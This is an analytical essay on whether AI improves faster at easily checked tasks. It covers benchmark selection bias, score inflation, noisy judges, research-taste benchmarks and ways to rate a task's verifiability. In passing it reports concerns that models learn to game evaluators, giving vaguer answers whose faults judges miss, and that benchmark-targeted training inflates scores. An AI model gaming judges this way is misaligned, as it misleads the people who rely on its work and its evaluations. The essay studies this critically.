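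People judge the models on the Arena, so selective reporting doesn't require an automated grader. A developer needs many inexpensive scores, which volunteers supplied on the Arena and a test suite can supply even more easily. A company would be unlikely to test 27 versions if it had to spend $50,000 on experts for each one.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to mention. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strongest models have nearly saturated both, which may be a sensible reason to drop them. A developer might also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the score would make a rival look good, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.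 *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers can highlight only the groups of tasks on which a model does well.

Outsiders can seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in just over half of those, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

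Still, developers' choices can't explain the whole record. The share with developers as the only source was highest for agentic benchmarks, at just 15.1%, and was 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Most of the single reports must therefore have come from outsiders. But outsiders also choose which benchmarks to use, and they usually have less money for grading.

### Staying in use until solved

Measuring a rate of improvement requires scores for models from different dates. These are much easier to get with an automated grader, because a researcher can run each new model as it appears and go back to test older ones. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham accepted that benchmarks with human graders are less convenient in this way, which makes it harder to try out an interesting model from a new Chinese company. Benchmarks of hard-to-check tasks are therefore more likely to have too few scores to show a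 trend.

Researchers can also abandon a benchmark because progress is too slow. Dehghani and colleagues say that interest fades when AI systems solve a benchmark or when researchers can no longer make meaningful progress on it. Scores on a solved benchmark form a curve that climbs from near zero to near 100%, while an abandoned benchmark has only a few low scores, which hardly anyone has a reason to chart.

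If AI improves faster at easily checked tasks, one might expect their benchmarks to saturate sooner. Akhtar and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind in 60 benchmarks. They measured the saturation of each one as

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the random error to expect in that gap. If the gap is half as large as the error, S is 0.78. The team counted anything from 0.7 up as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Benchmarks with closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice, were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. A benchmark's age and its number of tasks were more consistent predictors.

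Sceptics of the verifiability thesis can cite this result, but it is a weak test. Open-ended answers include computer programs, which a test suite can check. S measures how close the leading models' scores are, so a benchmark on which all five scored around 30% could count as highly saturated. The team could include only benchmarks with reasonably up-to-date leaderboards, so the sample had already passed most of the selection stages.

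### Benchmarks built just before progress arrives

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress in fields from mathematics to self-driving and found similar doubling times in many of them. METR cautioned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also thought it plausible that people choose benchmarks in fields likely to progress in the months after publication. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills mostly missing from the benchmarks METR used.

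The worry about timing makes sense because builders want a benchmark to be useful. A benchmark is obsolete on release if current models already solve its tasks, and it can't be used to compare models if none of them solves any task for five years. The best time to publish is just before AI systems start to succeed, so published benchmarks will tend to show fast progress regardless of the field's long-run rate.

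Some builders go further and select tasks that current models fail. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all got wrong. This kind of selection can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the builders keep the 500 or so that it gets wrong. Its score on the new benchmark is zero, but if they run the same model again, it will get about half of those questions right without having learned anything. Requiring five models to fail should reduce the effect, because more of the remaining questions will be hard rather than missed by chance. Filtering is also much easier with an answer key, since someone has to grade every model's answer to every candidate question before the benchmark exists.

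METR didn't know whether time horizons on benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor, which would leave doubling times unchanged, or grow at different rates. Suppose the real horizon doubles every seven months, and training on benchmark-like tasks doubles the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real one every year. The benchmark horizon would then double about every 4.4 months, and using it to estimate progress on real work would give the wrong pace as well as the wrong level.

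### Observation, effort and skill

The gates determine which progress people see, but benchmarks can also change what AI systems learn. Three causal paths are involved:

- Verifiability → training → skill. An automated grader provides more rewards and better ones, so the model improves at the task.
- Verifiability → benchmark → observation. Easy checking makes a benchmark affordable, so people can see whatever improvement there is.
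- Benchmark → developer effort → skill. Developers compete for a higher score, put more work into the task, and make their models better at it.

The verifiability thesis in its simplest form is that AI improves fastest at easily checked tasks because they are easier to train on. Selection bias could also produce the pattern, because progress on these tasks is easier to measure and report. A third explanation, that developers put more effort into these tasks, is harder to classify.

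*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks coordination devices because researchers, funders and customers all use the scores to make decisions. The paper simulates a market in which investors favour companies with high scores and the companies adjust their spending to raise them. The simulation can explore the consequences of this behaviour, but it isn't evidence that real companies act this way, because the behaviour was built into it.

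Two puzzle benchmarks offer a little evidence for this view. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, became famous, and Wohnig and colleagues mention reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top scores. Burnham told the Epoch AI podcast that it had become somewhat "bench-maxed", meaning that developers had worked on it for the sake of the score. Models have made halting progress on his team's benchmark of chess puzzles, presumably because AI companies care less about it. A chess program can check the answers almost instantly, so difficulty of checking doesn't explain the slow progress. But this is an offhand example, and chess puzzles may be harder for language models.

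Progress that comes from extra effort is real. If companies compete on programming benchmarks and their models get better at programming, users benefit. Whether this supports the verifiability thesis depends on why the companies chose programming.

If benchmark designers chose a task because it was easy to score, effort is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. Verifiability led to a benchmark, the benchmark attracted effort, and the effort produced skill. Proponents of the causal view can then attribute the whole gain to verifiability.

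If AI developers chose programming because customers would pay for it, commercial value may be a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. Software companies wrote test suites long before language models existed because faulty software costs them money, so commercial value helped make programming easy to check. It also gave AI developers a reason to work on programming. Verifiability and fast progress would then be correlated even if verifiability did nothing to speed progress.

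How much of a gap verifiability explains can depend heavily on why one field received more effort. Suppose AI gains 20 points a year in programming and 8 in legal drafting, but would gain 16 in legal drafting with equal effort. Effort then accounts for 8 points of the 12-point gap. If programming received more effort because it was easy to score, and easy scoring also accounts for the other 4 points, verifiability explains the whole gap. If programming received more effort because of its commercial value, verifiability explains at most 4 points.

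Comparing only fields with equal effort removes the influence of commercial value on effort, but it also removes any effect that verifiability has by attracting effort. A better question is whether developers would move people and computing to legal drafting if someone invented a cheap and reliable test of it while the value of legal work stayed the same. If they did, the extra effort would be an effect of verifiability.

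Both motives probably matter. Management accounts for a large share of total pay but a tiny share of benchmarks, which suggests that value alone isn't enough to attract attention. Total pay is only a rough guide, though, to what customers would spend on AI.

### When the score rises more than the skill

Score inflation occurs when a score rises by more than the skill it is supposed to measure. It differs from selection bias, where the score can be accurate but the task is unrepresentative, and from extra effort, where the model really has improved.

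Singh and colleagues produced something close to this by training models on a mixture of data and raising the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model improved on the kind of prompt people enter on the Arena, but anyone who read the score as a measure of general quality would have greatly overestimated the gain.

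Contamination, in which test questions get into the training data, is a more direct cause. Wohnig and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess hidden MMLU answer options 57% of the time, far more often than chance. Keeping the test private helps, though perhaps not always. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, switching from public to private benchmarks brought scores closer to customer satisfaction in most cases but moved them further away in a few.

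Coding benchmarks can inflate scores too, but faulty tasks may lower them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks examined across 168 benchmarks. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Inflated benchmark scores can make progress look faster only if the inflation grows over time, as it might when developers train on more and more material that resembles the test.

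### Which way the selection bias runs

Selection bias doesn't always make easily checked work look better. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy-to-check tasks and 100 hard-to-check ones, AI gains 20 points a year on half of each group and 4 points a year on the other half. Both groups improve by an average of 12 points a year, so verifiability makes no difference.

Benchmarks cover 80% of the easy-to-check tasks that are improving fast and 40% of those improving slowly. For hard-to-check tasks, the figures are 20% and 2%.

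| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-improving tasks with a benchmark | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Slow-improving tasks with a benchmark | 20 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| True average gain per year | 12 points | 12 points |
| Average over benchmarked tasks | 14.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Average if unmeasured tasks count as no progress | 8.8 points | 2.0 points |

The same benchmark results can lead to two opposite conclusions, both wrong. Someone who averages only the benchmarked tasks will conclude that AI improves faster at hard-to-check work, because the 11 hard-to-check benchmarks gain a total of 204 points, or 18.5 each, while the 60 easy-to-check ones gain 880, or 14.7 each. Someone who treats every unmeasured task as showing no progress will divide the same totals by 100 and conclude that AI improves about four times as fast at easy-to-check work.

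A little algebra shows why. If benchmarks cover a share f of the fast-improving tasks in a group and a share s of the slow ones, the two averages are

benchmarked tasks only: (20f + 4s) / (f + s)

unmeasured tasks counted as zero: (20f + 4s) / 2

The average over benchmarked tasks depends only on the ratio of f to s. In the hard-to-check group, a fast-improving task is ten times as likely as a slow one to have a benchmark, compared with only twice as likely in the easy-to-check group. That could happen if people pay for human grading only where AI already looks promising. If unmeasured tasks are counted as zero, the average falls whenever coverage falls, so having few benchmarks lowers the hard-to-check group's average.

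Other patterns of coverage would reverse the result for benchmarked tasks. If researchers built benchmarks for 10% of the hard-to-check tasks without regard to how fast AI was improving at them, the benchmarked tasks would average 12, the same as hard-to-check tasks overall. AI would then appear to improve faster at easy-to-check tasks, at 14.7.

Someone who remembers rapid gains on 40 easily checked tasks and only 10 hard-to-check ones, and concludes that easy checking explains the difference, is making much the same mistake as recording zero progress for every task without a benchmark. METR's comparison across fields uses only measured tasks, so selection could bias it in either direction. Similar doubling times among benchmarked fields could hide a real advantage for easily checked work.

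Surveys of benchmark coverage can't show which way the bias runs. A survey like Wang and colleagues' can estimate how much of a field benchmarks cover, which in this example is the average of f and s. But the direction of the bias depends on the ratio of f to s in each group, and finding that ratio requires knowing how fast AI is improving at tasks that have no benchmark.

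## The view that progress on hard-to-check work is real but poorly recorded

Some researchers think AI is improving at a good pace on tasks that have no benchmark. In their view, people overlook this because they ask only whether a piece of work is good enough to use, and often disagree about the answer.

The weaker version of this view is that AI systems are getting better at hard-to-check work, perhaps slowly, which is compatible with the verifiability thesis. The stronger version is that they are improving about as fast at hard-to-check work as at easily checked work, and that the apparent gap comes from poor measurement. If that were true, the thesis would be false. Showing that hidden progress exists is much easier than showing that it is equally fast.

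### Progress below the threshold

Most people judge AI's research skills by using it. Suppose a user asks a model to design an experiment, and the design isn't good enough. A year later, a newer model's design isn't good enough either. The second design may have been much closer to acceptable, but the user remembers two failures and concludes that nothing has changed.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) illustrates this threshold effect with one research task. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on using debate to supervise AI systems. In the experiment, two debaters argue over an image of a handwritten digit, one defending the true label and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that picks a winner after six pixels. The debaters choose pixels by Monte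 Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game to find a promising move.

The essay scores each attempt by how many of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction it met. GPT-3's code soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier correctly but made conceptual mistakes, such as having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. In one of its three attempts, o1 became the first model to build a real search tree and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote mostly correct code with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onward substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

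The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A pass/fail test hides this progress because almost every attempt before GPT-5 fails, so the ability seems to arrive all at once.

Simple arithmetic can produce a jump like this. If a model meets each requirement with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all 14 with probability q¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
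|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 98% | 13.7 | 75% |

A model that goes from meeting 50% of a task's requirements to meeting 80% meets four more of them, but someone who gives it three attempts still has only a one-in-eight chance of seeing it pass. Going from 90% to 98% adds about one requirement and triples the pass rate. Pass/fail scoring therefore hides early progress and exaggerates late progress.

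Easily checked tasks have the same problem, but a researcher with a test suite can count partial passes with no extra work and add easier or harder tasks until every model can solve some. For hard-to-check work, somebody has to write the requirements and grade each attempt against them, and few people do.

The essay offers its result as a motivating example, and it covers only one task, which is mostly code. A missing minus sign that ruins the experiment counts the same as a less serious error. The task also became fairly easy to check once there was a list of its 14 requirements. For work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody knows what the requirements would be, the example is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, AI systems should become useful at that work quite suddenly, after years of apparently poor results.

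### Noisy judges

Unreliable judges also obscure progress. Let p be the share of a model's work that is good, and e the probability that a judge reverses the right verdict. The judge passes (1 − e)p of the work correctly and e(1 − p) by mistake, which add up to

observed pass rate = e + (1 − 2e)p

If graders misjudge good and bad work at the same rate, e = 0.2, a model whose share of good work rises from 30% to 60% appears to improve from 38% to 56%. The measured gain is 18 points, while the true gain is 30.

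Smaller gains are harder to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 39 judgments per model from a perfect judge, but about 117 from this imperfect one. Few studies will collect that many when each judgment takes an expert's time.

For a grader that errs equally often in both directions, the factor 1 − 2e is the J from the training experiments. Unreliable grading therefore both weakens the reward in training and shrinks the improvement people see. Slow recorded progress in a field with poor judges could mean that the models learn slowly, or that they learn quickly and people can't tell.

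If e stays constant, random error flattens the observed curve but doesn't change its shape. A researcher who can estimate e can solve the equation for p and recover the true gain. Rapid improvement would look like no improvement only if the judge were close to guessing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones, but the human judgments it relied on were noisy. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards for preferences the researchers felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% but left just 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them,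 and almost every model was within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing.

A rough calculation suggests that noise in the researchers' judgments explains little of the models' low scores. Two people who each err with probability e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 77% agreement implies that e is about 13% and each researcher is right about 87% of the time. Fable 5's 60% would then correspond to being right on about 64% of the pairs. This assumes that the researchers err independently and that each pair has a right answer, neither of which is certain.

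*TASTE* is less informative about progress. Each model's score has a margin of error of around ten points, so the benchmark could easily miss a real improvement of that size between generations. Studies that ask software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code also have to allow for noise in their verdicts.

Judges' errors can also exaggerate progress. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that models have become better at avoiding mistakes people can detect. Their answers may therefore be getting vaguer and harder to disprove without becoming more accurate. Suppose 30% of both an old and a new model's work is good, and a judge rejects a fifth of the good work from each. If the judge accepts 20% of the old model's bad work but 40% of the new model's, because its faults are harder to spot, the pass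 rate rises from 38% to 52% even though the share of good work hasn't changed.

### Choosing experiments

People often cite research taste as a hard-to-check skill that lags behind programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark provides the problems and tests the other two abilities on eight AI research tasks.

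The model under test describes an experiment in general terms. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours have passed. Because the same agent always writes the code, a model can't make up for poor choices with better programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

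The main measure is the compute multiplier, the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4's was 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence for the third view, because a supposedly lagging skill has been improving very quickly.

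But in the same runs, the models' final scores relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but its score is only 0.1 higher than the expert's at that point. Someone comparing research taste with programming could therefore defend a doubling time of either three months or nearly fifteen. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The models' errors have shrunk gradually since GPT-4 Turbo, closing about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that randomness makes unavoidable.

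It is also unclear how much of this skill is hard to check. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to do it). TasteVal tests only tactical taste, on tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the model sees a score on practice data after each submission. Nobody can check whether an experiment is a wise choice when the model proposes it, but the results are available within hours. A choice of research direction can't be checked that quickly.

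Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four tasks to test how much the models relied on it. The models knew a hidden measure existed but not how it worked. Without the score, Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057 and Opus 5.0's from 1.12 to 0.54. These drops are equivalent to losing three or four months of improvement at the recent pace.

Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about nine times as efficient without it. Removing the score lowered both models' performance but didn't noticeably reduce the improvement from one to the other. The verifiability thesis is about the rate of improvement, so this result counts against it, but only weakly. With only two models and four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the true rates of improvement could differ considerably.

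In almost every run, both models also built their own test sets to replace the missing score, and Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden data. Building such a test is possible when the goal is a measurably better AI model, but much harder when the goal is a valuable new line of research. The experiment also removed the score only during the work, after both models had finished their training, so the result can't show whether practice on easily checked tasks had taught them to choose experiments well.

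Claude Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either: 72% combined published methods, 20% followed known recipes and 8% modified an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to show originality.

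The models were clearly worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much its score varied.

Opus 5.0 roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks when it could see the score, but it performed near chance on *TASTE*. Differences between the benchmarks could partly explain this gap, since they cover different subjects and one scores choices by their results while the other scores them by experts' opinions. But the gap is also what one would expect if TasteVal mostly measured the checkable part of research taste, and it is unknown how fast the harder-to-check part is improving.

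### Whether skills rise together

If gains in programming and mathematics bring similar gains everywhere else, the lack of good benchmarks for hard-to-check work matters much less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) comes close to saying that gains spread this way, claiming that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve."

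Anthropic's internal data show large gains. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

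These figures support the claim that several skills are improving, but not that they follow the same curve. The success rate on open-ended tasks rose by about eight points a month, while the share of better next steps rose by less than three. Points on two different tests aren't comparable, so the figures can't show whether the skills are improving at the same rate.

Open-ended work can also be easy to check. Anthropic gives the example of an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew where to look, but once Claude found the faulty setting, it could reproduce the crash and confirm the fix. A Claude model also judged whether each session had succeeded.

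The test of next steps comes closer to measuring research judgment, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, but suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI systems failed at for a while and then learned.

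Eight months earlier, Ord had given a reason to expect skills to diverge in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The essay starts with how much a model can learn from each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. In pretraining, every token provides about 3 bits of information by Ord's estimate. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In reinforcement learning on a long task, a model may write a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. Reinforcement learning therefore offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing.

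Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains, though Ord's best guess is that they are narrow. When DeepMind used it to train agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved models at thousands of things their developers never had in mind, because the training text covered so many subjects. A higher benchmark score used to be a good sign that a model had also improved at skills nobody had tested. Ord expects it to be a weaker sign as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because the gains will be concentrated in the areas they choose to train.

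Ord calls this a hypothesis and points out several weaknesses. A model may not absorb all the information in text, and much of that information is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A reward for partial success can also carry more than one bit. Ord's argument is about skills that developers don't train, which aren't always hard to check. But reinforcement learning with automated graders can't train a skill that no program can grade, so if its gains stay narrow, hard-to-check skills will benefit least.

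Anthropic and Ord disagree about transfer, which is how much improvement on trained tasks carries over to others. Suppose programming and legal strategy could be scored on comparable scales. If a model gains 10 points at programming and 9 at legal strategy, Anthropic's reading is nearly right. If it gains only 3 at legal strategy, progress there is real but slow, as the verifiability thesis predicts.

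Neither has measured transfer. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. If so, its rapid improvement would be a by-product of general progress. That would be good evidence of transfer, but only to tasks that also have a quick and reliable score.

Transfer between hard-to-check skills may be weaker. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it was unclear how well improvement on one hard-to-check research benchmark would carry over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger by now if such transfer were easy. This argument depends on how weak today's models seem at such work, but the threshold effect makes that impression an unreliable guide to how much they have improved.

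## How to rate a task's verifiability without looking at its benchmark

Testing any of these three views requires a way to tell which tasks are easy to check. The simplest rule is to count a task as easy to check if it has an automated grader, but this makes the verifiability thesis almost impossible to test, because the comparison group would be tasks without graders, few of which have scores from more than one date.

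The rule can also reverse cause and effect. People have more reason to write a grader for a task once AI systems start to do it well, so a task might count as verifiable in 2026 because AI improved at it in 2024.

Automated graders can also give unreliable verdicts. *Veritas* cites a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, all of which had automated graders. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the review discarded 68.3% overall.

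It would be even worse to call a task verifiable because AI does it well, since no result could then count against the thesis. If AI systems mastered legal strategy next year, a supporter could say that legal strategy must have been easy to check all along.

### What a sound measure needs

Researchers should settle on a measure of verifiability before they see how fast AI is improving at the tasks. The measure also has to work for tasks that have no benchmark, and different raters should give similar ratings when they use it.

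Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, show how to fix a measure in advance. They had two Claude models rate 18,796 task statements from the O*NET job catalogue for how far a worker could hand each task over to an AI agent. This differs from verifiability, but much of the procedure would carry over. They registered their hypotheses and their rubric (the written scoring guide) before the main run, and their program would not start if anyone had altered the rubric. The rubric contained no example tasks, since an example could influence the ratings of similar tasks.

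They also stated in advance that their index would add little to existing measures of how exposed occupations are to AI if it correlated with them above 0.80. The correlation with the best-known measure was 0.93. A verifiability rating needs a similar test against AI ability. A high correlation wouldn't prove that the rating was circular, because the thesis predicts some correlation, but it would leave few tasks on which researchers could distinguish verifiability from AI ability.

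Researchers can include tasks that have no benchmark by drawing from a list of what people do at work, such as O*NET. METR has rated tasks for several properties, but only tasks already in its suite.

Reliable ratings are harder to get. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same rubric and the same tasks and asked how exposed each task was to AI. Agreement was as low as 57%, and the highest average exposure rating was 3.6 times the lowest. Some estimates of AI's effect on local employment changed from clearly negative to slightly positive when a different model did the rating.

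Small changes in how a model is asked to rate tasks can also change its ratings. In a pilot, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared rating 25 tasks at a time with rating them one by one. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.60 or less, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Telling the model that it was a coding agent raised its average rating from 1.33 to 1.64 out of 3. In the main run, AI agents could take over at least part of 35% of the world's working time according to one model's ratings, and 51% according to the other's.

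Even excellent agreement wouldn't be enough, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

### Five candidate measures

One approach is to divide the time a competent person needs to check a piece of work by the time needed to do it. But the cost of training depends on the absolute checking time. Suppose a report takes a month to write and a day to check, while a simple sum takes ten seconds each to do and to check. The report has a much better ratio, but in an eight-hour day one person can check 2,880 sums and only one report. A study should therefore record both times. It should also state how accurate the check has to be, since a lawyer can "check" a contract in one minute by skimming it.

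Agreement among blinded experts measures something else, which is whether a field has a shared standard. Several experts judge the same work without knowing who or what produced it, or what the other experts think. Raw agreement can mislead here. If 90% of the work is good, two people who each approve 90% of it at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

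If experts would agree about 82% of the time by chance, observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Even a high kappa doesn't mean the experts are right, since physicians agreed for centuries that bloodletting was good medicine.

A third measure compares a quick check with a slow, thorough one. Researchers collect good and bad examples of finished work, establish their quality through a long review, and give other people ten minutes to judge each example. They then calculate J, the share of good work that passes minus the share of bad work that passes, as they would for an automated grader. This measure matches the causal view most closely, because the reward signal in training also depends on J.

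*VerifierBench* (2026) runs a similar test on checks written by AI. A model sees a task but not its hidden test cases, and must write a program that judges solutions. The benchmark then measures how many right solutions the program accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. Scoring the programs this way requires a trustworthy reference verdict, which limits the choice of tasks. *VerifierBench* began with 267 tasks and kept 222, and its screening removed every task from Terminal-Bench. A study of human checkers would have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody has a thorough check for work such as choosing a research programme. The result also depends on the wrong solutions, which should include plausible failures because gibberish is easy to reject.

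The delay before anyone knows a task's true outcome is easy to record. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts a compiler error, which appears within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail. Delay is a poor guide when people can judge the work before the outcome arrives, as when engineers check a bridge design by calculation. A short delay doesn't always mean the work is easy to verify, either. A trader knows the day's profit by evening, but one day's profit is weak evidence about a strategy.

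Finally, people or language models can rate verifiability from a written description of the task. This is the only one of the five methods that is practical for thousands of tasks, including those nobody has measured. But a description may leave out what a checker needs to know. In an example from *Veritas*, an AI system has to issue a refund. The company's policy also requires it to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, but the task description omits both requirements.

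_Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_ (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that many looked too narrowly at tasks and left out other parts of doing a job well, such as adapting to change. Anyone who rates a task from its description in 2026 may also know how well AI does it, which can influence the rating.

Using an AI model as the checker would make this last problem worse. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy at checking answers to a type of task correlated strongly with their accuracy at solving it, so ranking tasks by how well AI checks them would partly rank them by how well AI does them. The ratio of checking accuracy to solving accuracy is more useful. It was higher for Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than for tasks such as factual recall, where checking an answer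 takes much the same knowledge as giving one. But the ratio would need to be remeasured for each new generation of models.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the largest attempt to rate tasks for something like verifiability. Its reinforcement learning (RL) Feasibility Index covers 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations. The index estimates how feasible it would be to build an environment in which a language model could learn each task by RL.

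The main rater, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first checks whether each task requires a physical body. It gives a zero to tasks that do, which made up 43.9% of the total. It scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score.

| Dimension | What a score of 10 means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
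| Simulability | The setting is digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | Feedback is immediate and covers every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The work is pure text or code, or goes through a machine interface | 6.6 |
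| Output tangibility | The task leaves a self-contained product to inspect | 6.6 |

The index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

Only three of the dimensions (verification method, feedback density and output tangibility) are mainly about checking. The others describe how easy the task is to practise or learn. A task that scores 2 for verification method and 8 for everything else has an index of 69. One that scores 10 for verification method and 6 for everything else has an index of 61, even though a program can check it perfectly.

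Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by arguing that a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no more suitable for RL than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can verify. That seems to be a reason to let the weakest score limit the total, whereas an average lets a strong score make up for a weak one.

Such uneven scores seem to be uncommon, because a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight dimensions. This may be because tasks tend to be good or bad for RL in every respect. But the model scores all eight dimensions in one response, after reasoning about the task as a whole, so its overall judgment may also affect every score. Either way, it would be hard to use these scores to separate the effect of verifiability from that of, say, simulability.

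Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest, at 75 to 76. Surprisingly, some occupations, such as power plant operators, air traffic controllers and railroad conductors, scored high on this index but low on a widely used measure of exposure to language models. Tomei and Klein Teeselink explain that this work involves little text but has clear outcomes, a limited set of actions and instruments that give immediate feedback.

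This argument is sensible for the routine part of the job, because instruments show at once whether a generator's output is within its limits. It is much harder to check whether an operator would handle a rare failure well, and handling such failures may be most of what the operator's skill is for.

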